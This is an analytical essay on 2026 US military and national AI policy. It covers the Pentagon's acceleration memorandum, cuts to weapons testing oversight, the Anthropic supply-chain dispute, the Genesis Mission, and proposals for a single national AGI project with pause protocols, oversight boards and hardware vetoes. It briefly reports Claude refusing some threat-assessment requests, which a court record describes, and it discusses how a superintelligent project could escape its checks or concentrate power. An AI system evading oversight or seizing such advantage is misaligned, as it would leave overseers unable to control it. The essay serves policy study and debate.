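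The memorandum sets no measure for errors, accidents or near misses. A targeting system that often failed would presumably score badly on mission impact, but a rare and serious fault might not affect the monthly figures. Managers whose budgets depend on speed and usage would have little reason to look for such faults, as the multitask model predicts.

Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The memorandum calls for eliminating "blockers" to several processes, including test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the tests themselves count as blockers, though "blockers" could also mean whatever slows testing down.

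There is a reasonable case for hurrying. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the foreign policy think tank FPRI, argues that bureaucratic friction keeps American forces from using technology that already exists, while China is good at working on a large scale. Frequent trials with real users can also expose faults that a paper review would miss. But Hegseth wrote that the United States already leads in military AI and must build on that lead. Aschenbrenner wanted the country to use part of its lead to work on safety, and the memorandum does not describe any point at which the Pentagon would do so.

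The first demonstrations were due in July 2026 (Forecast International, *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy*, 2026). In early June the department chose 25 companies for Crucible 2, a Swarm Forge event (Jamison, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, 2026). On June 25 it launched Agent Network, whose first uses include predictive targeting. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision" (MeriTalk, *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*). There is no clear public record of whether the July demonstrations took place or how well the systems worked.

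### The meaning of "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth's memorandum tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment. If it uses the term as AI researchers do, the Pentagon would be accepting models that may not pursue the aims their developers intend.

The word may also have its ordinary bureaucratic meaning. Elsewhere in the memorandum, "aligned" and "aligns" describe policies that agree with one another, and the sentence comes just after a demand to shorten cycle times. Hegseth may have meant that officials should not wait for every office to agree. The memorandum doesn't make clear which meaning he intended, but the difference matters less than it seems, because safety testers work in some of the offices whose agreement takes time.

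On either reading, the memorandum contains no estimate of the two risks it compares. By contrast, the Pentagon's 1968 standards for nuclear weapons stated the acceptable risk in numbers. The memorandum also applies the same rule to an office assistant and to a system that helps choose targets.

### Military testing after the 2025 cuts

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive duties that Congress has written into law. The most important body with such duties is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently checks whether new weapons work before troops depend on them. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* also cites binding provisions in the 2026 defence authorisation act.

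Hegseth had cut DOT&E sharply in May 2025, more than seven months before the AI strategy. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his explanation that an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that the cuts put service members at risk.

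The office has regained some of the posts it lost. *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026) shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of weapons programmes it oversees also fell, for several reasons, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The number of programmes per post still rose, from 3 before the cuts to about 3.8 in January 2026. Staff told GAO that they had received programmes in fields they did not know well, and that weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops.

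The law on testing is weakest for the Pentagon's fastest projects. A purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition lets the armed services skip some of the usual steps. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on this route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid tests, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight explicitly. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* acknowledges that testing has to keep pace with AI and autonomous weapons, which will be hard with half as many posts.

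The public can also see less of the results. In August 2026 two Democrats in Congress, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, complained that DOT&E had taken its reports off its public website. Readers now need a Defense Department access card, although the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That danger is plausible for new reports, but it is a poor reason to withdraw old ones, which adversaries could already have copied in the years they were public.

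### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The company would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, and Hegseth's January memorandum ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every new AI contract within 180 days.

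Talks broke down in February 2026. Hegseth publicly called Anthropic a supply chain risk and issued the formal decision on March 3. Thubron notes in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the US government more often applies this label to foreign adversaries, and that Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive it. Besides ending the company's own contract, the label requires military contractors to certify that they do not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

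Both sides argued about reliability. Anthropic said that current models were not dependable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, and that AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. The Pentagon said that commanders had to know a model would carry out lawful tasks when needed. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic had built a special version, Claude Gov, to handle more of this work, but kept the two restrictions.

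The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The law at issue in California defines a supply chain risk as an adversary that may sabotage or subvert government systems. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Judge Rita Lin found the Pentagon had used this law for "unlawful retaliation". Lin saw no sign that officials had reason to expect sabotage, and concluded that they wanted to make a public example of a company that had criticised them.

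The other law covers anyone who could disrupt or manipulate a system, whatever the motive. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under that law in a 2–1 vote. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that a contractor who enforces restrictions openly and honestly is not the kind of risk Congress meant.

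Both rulings remained in force in late November. On October 13, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

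Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, supported Anthropic's request. In a brief summarised in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warn that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could get it blacklisted. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank sided with the government, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier models pose.

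The Pentagon has a fair point that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. But it could have acted on that by buying from another company, without blacklisting Anthropic. The appeals court's reasoning could discourage technical safeguards as well as contract terms, because the majority treated restrictions built into Anthropic's model as evidence of the risk. A developer that wants military business now has a reason to train its models to refuse fewer requests. The dispute did not stop Anthropic from doing safety research, but it made one product of that research a disadvantage in dealing with the government.

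### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. NASA Watch's *Launching the Genesis Mission Without NASA* (2025) quotes the order's promise of "a new age of AI‑accelerated innovation and discovery". The goal is to double the productivity of science within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

Federal officials have compared the mission to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Like them, it mobilises scientists nationally, but it has no single product to finish. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The Department of Energy published the list of projects, most of which are very different from the secret race to build a bomb.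 They range from separating rare earths to running particle accelerators.

The projects share the American Science and Security Platform, which gives researchers access to supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) describes how the platform links the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories with industry and universities. The platform also has military users. In his memorandum, Hegseth promised to support it and draw on its computing power. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, does classified AI work for the mission.

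That agency and the Pentagon also plan to use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon parts, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. Earlier computer calculations made some warheads look safer than they were, so an AI system that certifies parts faster would need careful checking.

The announced money comes from many sources, and some of the amounts probably overlap, so they cannot simply be added together.

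| Date | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | AI projects for science, largely at national laboratories |
| July 2026 | $293 million | Research funding available when the first 278 projects were chosen |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Commitments from more than 15 federal agencies |
| July 2026 | More than $800 million | Contributions from companies and other partners, possibly including free services |
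| October 2026 | $159 million | Awards to 12 larger projects |

The first figure comes from Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025), and the information on the partners' contributions comes from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The first year's total had reached 297 projects by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

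None of these announcements sets aside money for AI safety research. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) lists October awards on topics including fusion, geothermal energy, enzymes and quantum computing. The closest to safety research is a project at Argonne National Laboratory that will use AI partly to verify scientific software. Some of the July projects concern other kinds of safety, such as storing nuclear waste. Smaller projects or classified work may include research on whether AI systems are reliable, so the share going to AI safety is unknown, but nothing public suggests it is large.

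The Genesis Mission never had a safety purpose to drift from, but it might still drift from civilian science towards weapons. The Energy Department put more than $250 million from its own budget into research awards. The Pentagon said it was on track to commit more than $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion later, which together would be about six times as much as those awards. Military money could then shape which questions scientists ask, as it did in oceanography.

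Other scientists worry that they are losing research money to the mission. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads it, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. He told Axios (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026) that the effort would last only if Congress provided more research money and wrote the mission into law. In such a law, Congress could reserve part of the budget for safety research at the laboratories, which already have the computers and the security clearances.

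### Earlier responsible-AI policies at the Pentagon

The Pentagon had an AI safety policy before 2026. It adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, added six tenets of "Responsible AI" in 2021, and published a plan with 64 tasks in 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the policy was supposed to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, and to speed up their adoption, because troops would more readily use systems they trusted. Speed was therefore an official goal well before Hegseth, but in 2026 he put it first and redefined Responsible AI. The term now includes using models without company restrictions on lawful military uses, and without what the memorandum calls ideological "tuning".

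The work was already in decline by then. A council that helped parts of the department carry out the policy stopped meeting in late 2024, under President Biden, and did not resume until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, though one of these was helping to write government-wide guidance on AI risks. The division responsible for the policy was allowed ten staff but had three in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished that April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

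GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the department's 378 AI projects, too few to represent the whole department. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in using their systems in the field, which suggests that many teams look for problems. Four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it entered service. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

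Hegseth's strategy is not mission drift, because he openly put speed first and the Pentagon's purpose was always to fight wars, not to study AI safety. The earlier responsible-AI programme is a better example of drift, because its official aims stayed the same for years while posts stayed empty and tasks went unfinished. Rivalry with China probably was not the main cause of the programme's decline, since much of it came before the 2026 strategy and officials described ordinary shortages of time and staff. The strategy has made recovery harder, because all existing AI guidance must now conform to it. In October 2026 GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but its AI office had already told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the vacant posts while it reorganised.

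## Proposals for a single national AI project

A national project would build frontier models under the government's direct control, unlike the Pentagon's AI programme and the Genesis Mission. Some supporters want one in order to beat China, others to make AI safer or to take power from the owners of AI companies, and these aims call for quite different projects.

### Who has proposed what

The best-known proposal came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, noted that this view was gaining influence, but most US policy still aimed at a general technological lead over China.

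Leopold Aschenbrenner had made the military case that June in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give a decisive advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He also thought hopes for a safety treaty were "fanciful", as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* recounts. If he is right on both points, a country has to win the race, and it can be cautious only if it gets well ahead.

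Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and leading Western companies. He modelled it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and receive technology in return, though he acknowledged the programme's notorious delays and overspending. The partners would start with a pilot, invest more as they learned from it, absorb the remaining Western projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He ranked this plan against two alternatives.

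| Quality | Private companies | National project | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's own judgements. A national project ranks first only for security, and if all seven qualities counted equally, it would do no better overall than private companies.

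Calls from the American left in 2026 are mainly about who owns AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would hold half the stock of large AI companies. The plan would also give the government voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions, according to *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a hostile column in Reason. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026) reports that the fund would first pay dividends to Americans and later support services such as healthcare and housing. The companies would stay separate, so they could keep racing each other unless the government used its votes to stop them.

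In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the state to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes a less drastic use of the same law. The president might compel companies to accept government contracts that take up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would create something close to a national project without a change of ownership, though its legality might depend on Congress and the courts.

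### How fewer competitors could mean more safety

A national project would end the race among American companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

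A much simpler race with invented numbers shows why. Suppose n equal competitors each spend a share s of their resources on speed. A competitor's chance of winning is its spending on speed divided by everyone's, and if it wins, the chance of catastrophe is s. Enmity, e, is again how much a competitor minds losing, from 0 to 1. Spending more on speed improves the chance of winning but makes the prize more dangerous. The two effects balance when

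s = (n − 1)e / (n + (n − 1)e)

| Race | Enmity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 0.3 | 19% |
| Five companies | 1 | 44% |
| Two equal national projects | 0.3 | 13% |
| Two equal national projects | 1 | 33% |
| Two national projects, one with five times the resources | 1 | 27% |
| One project with no rival | Any | Close to 0 |

At any given level of enmity, merging five companies into one project lowers the risk, even if a foreign government responds with an equal project. But if the companies could tolerate losing to each other and the two governments could not, the merger would raise the risk from 19 to 33 per cent. A fivefold advantage in resources would reduce it only to 27 per cent. The case for a merger therefore depends on whether a foreign rival is racing and how much each government fears losing.

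In the full model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies in a sufficiently crowded market keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model. It also makes AGI safer on arrival when there are few companies, but more dangerous when the market is crowded.

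UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work, reports that a government project could also help while private companies continued. If it put safety ahead of speed, its competitors might become more cautious too. This is good support for a cautious public project, but the caution is an assumption of the model, and critics of a government takeover doubt that it would last. Companies in the model also choose only once, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out, so the model cannot show whether a careful project would stay careful as a rival caught up.

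### Computing power, security and a single standard

Pooling American computing power in a single project could lengthen the country's lead in AI. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that faster American development could reduce racing, because a country with a longer lead can slow down later, when AI becomes most dangerous.

A developer can lose its lead in AI if its model is stolen. A spy who copied the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would get most of the benefit of the training without paying for it. RAND, a research organisation, grades AI security from level 1 to level 5, where level 5 can stop the most determined attacks by the most capable states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put the leading companies at level 2 or 3 and thought it very unlikely that any could reach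 level 4 or 5 within months. A national project could use the government's security services to protect its models. Forethought replies that the government could also protect several companies, and that one very large project would attract more serious attacks.

A single project could also apply one rule for when to stop development. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A project with no domestic competitor would not need that exception, though its leaders could make the same argument about China.

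### How a national project could provoke a rival

Katzke and Futerman accept the main premises of the argument for racing but argue that these premises make racing self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent, China would see an American project close to success as a threat to its survival. China might then attack data centres or chip factories before the project could finish.

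They consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this:

- China might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
- The United States might hide its progress. This is unlikely to work, because a project of this size uses a great deal of electricity, equipment and skilled labour.
- China might believe that it could still win. But then the race would be close, and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

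The third possibility is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. A lead long enough to allow time for safety work might also be long enough to frighten a rival into attacking. If the rival could steal the technology instead, it would have less reason to attack, but the lead would disappear.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence. They propose a system of deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each state would hold back from pursuing superintelligence because it expected others to sabotage its project. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a state would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

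This is an argument against a national project meant to win a race, since the project would be the obvious target. But deterrence has its own dangers. If AI made data centres very hard to hack, bombing might be the only threat left. A state could also mistake an ordinary training run for a forbidden one. And better algorithms might eventually let developers do without large data centres, which would leave a rival with little to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence might give safety work more time, but they cannot tell whether it would carry a greater risk of nuclear war than a race would.

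### Lost scrutiny and concentrated power

Competing companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them seem responsible. Forethought calls this a race to the top and expects much of it to disappear under a single project. Fewer people outside the project would know enough to expose a hidden flaw, or to notice if someone had secretly trained a model to be loyal to one person. The project's leaders might also find it harder to pause at the critical moment, because they would have justified the project as necessary to beat China.

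A race can damage safety research even if funding for that research stays the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also much less useful if nobody can stop development when a model fails them.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligent system able to overpower foreign armies would also give the few people in charge of it a similar advantage over everyone else in their own country, making a coup much easier. If several companies developed AI instead, they would at least be separate centres of power. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though its researchers are very uncertain. They also put the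 chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who thought such a disaster much more likely could accept the rest of their argument and still want one cautious project.

### The size of the lead and the rival's intentions

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they don't, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which they consider just as bad as losing control of their own, whether or not China can control it. Officials who care only about national survival will build it, because building carries the lower risk. But if inspections convinced them that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5 per cent, they would wait for the same reason. Their decision therefore depends on their estimate of what China will do, even though the danger of the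 technology is the same in both cases.

The two papers against racing differ on how much trust restraint requires. Katzke and Futerman use illustrative payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint has an expected payoff of 10q and racing has one of 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above about 11 per cent.

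Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less optimistic. In one of their tables, a state that races alone gets a payoff of 3, the same as if both states had held back, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, a state loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and does better by racing if its rival races too, so even slight doubt about the rival favours racing. Their case for restraint therefore depends heavily on agreements that each side can verify.

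They also question how large a lead has to be. Suppose AI advances through numbered levels. If level 30 is decisive only against a rival at level 15 or below, a country one level ahead gains little. A decisive lead would then be hard to get, because the rival could copy, steal or sabotage while it was behind. A country that falls slightly behind would also have less to fear, which weakens the case for racing.

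| Argument | What has to be true about the lead | What has to be true about the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The country must win the race | Even a short lead gives a decisive advantage | It will race whatever the country does |
| A national project can spend its lead on safety | The lead is long and safe from theft | It will neither catch up quickly nor attack |
| Merging companies ends the race | No lead is necessary | No foreign rival is racing hard |
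| A national project will provoke a rival | The rival expects the lead to become decisive | It is not yet racing as hard as it can |
| A national project concentrates power | The project gets far ahead of everyone else at home | Nothing |

The argument for winning the race is hard to reconcile with the argument for using a lead to work on safety. If even a short lead is decisive, the rival has a strong reason to attack before the leader can finish its safety work.

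In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers gave away many of their best models. China's open-weight releases and divided chip supply in 2026 still mostly support this view, but the United States now talks much more like a country in a race. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said in September, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and added that there would probably be no second place. A large American project founded on that belief could help start such a race.

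### Seven safety features for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a US government AGI project safer if one goes ahead, without taking a position on whether it should. She drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance but does not say how many there were or how she chose among their ideas, so her list of proposals is best read as informed advice. Much of the list adapts practices from nuclear regulation, aviation and manufacturing.

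| Feature | Main requirement | Part of the worry it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous abilities quickly and have a protected way to dissent | Secrecy removes criticism; safety staff lose authority |
| Pause protocols | Staff can halt training, and work resumes only with evidence that it is safe | Safety staff lose authority |
| Board oversight | Independent experts have legal power to refuse new training or uses | Safety staff lose independence and authority |
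| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the danger | Secrecy removes criticism; the state rewards visible advantage |
| Geopolitics division | A separate office tracks rivals and plans for crises | Rivalry raises the value of speed |
| Verification project | Researchers develop ways to check international agreements | Rivalry raises the value of speed |
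| Automated research plan | The board limits how much AI can speed up AI research | Rivalry raises the value of speed |

The pause protocols would give junior staff unusual power. Any technical employee who suspected serious and immediate danger could have a training run stopped through a duty officer. Keeping it stopped would require a written justification within about an hour, and then approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Toyota lets assembly-line workers stop production in a similar way. A disloyal employee could misuse this power, but a false alarm would cause only a short delay.

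The board would also have to approve each major step, such as starting to train a model or using it inside the project. Technical staff would first present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe enough. If they could not make the case, the project would stop. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, much as the Drell panel wanted to do for nuclear weapons.

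Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal process for dissent, which Joseph Rotblat did not have when he left Los Alamos. It is modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection, ideally with no one from that employee's chain of command on the panel. In an AGI project, a representative could present the objection to keep the employee anonymous.

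The geopolitics division would be separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The verification project would also be separate from the main project, perhaps at Sandia, and could work with other countries because its research would be less sensitive. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods for monitoring each other's nuclear explosions, although they were still rivals.

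The plan for automated research would limit how much AI systems could speed up their own development. If the systems made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to check it. The plan would also list safety research for them to do.

The seven features do less to address rewards and money. A regular estimate of the chance of catastrophe would give Congress a number to consider alongside the latest test scores, which might make safety work more visible. But no feature reserves a share of the budget or computing power for safety, or changes who gets promoted, so a project could keep all seven while its safety teams shrank. The auditors would partly make up for the loss of outside critics, but they would still work inside a secret programme, and the public would see only what officials let the auditors publish.

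### What would make a government keep them

Hastings-Woodhouse expects the features to delay AGI, because nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for a model much more capable than today's. If Congress founded the project to race to AGI, as the 2024 commission wanted, the features would be hardest to keep when they worked as intended, because the board's first refusal would look like a failure of the project. She also concedes that fear of falling behind could influence how much risk the board accepted, even if its members did not intend it to.

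A law would help because it is harder to change than an internal rule, but it might not be enough. The Pentagon's testing office kept its legal duties in 2025 but lost about half its posts. Congress would therefore have to protect the board's staff, budget and access to models as well as its formal powers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president nominate the board's members and the Senate confirm them, as with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Fixed terms would make it harder to remove someone after four days, as the White House did with Collin Burns.

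One proposal would require a supermajority for the most dangerous steps. On a board of five, a two-thirds rule would require four votes, so two members with doubts could block a step. The Navy's submarine programme gives its technical authority a similar power to withhold approval, but the Navy has no reason to fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage while it repairs a submarine.

Trump has considered a much looser arrangement than a single national project. In September 2026 he said he might create a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain how it would work, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

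Even a strong law might not restrain the project once it had succeeded. Forethought asked what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks, and found no convincing answer. Competition restrains companies whether they like it or not, but a government can abandon its own rules. One partial remedy is to centralise only the most dangerous work. The project would train and test the largest models, then share slightly weaker ones with private companies. This would keep some expertise and power outside the government.

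Another safeguard is to build a veto into the hardware. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after several parties had each approved it with a digital key. If allied governments or an independent board held some of the keys, a president could not start such a run without their approval. The chips would take time to develop, and an American project could try to replace them with ordinary ones. The other parties would have to insist on the special chips at the start, while the project still needed their money, equipment or consent.
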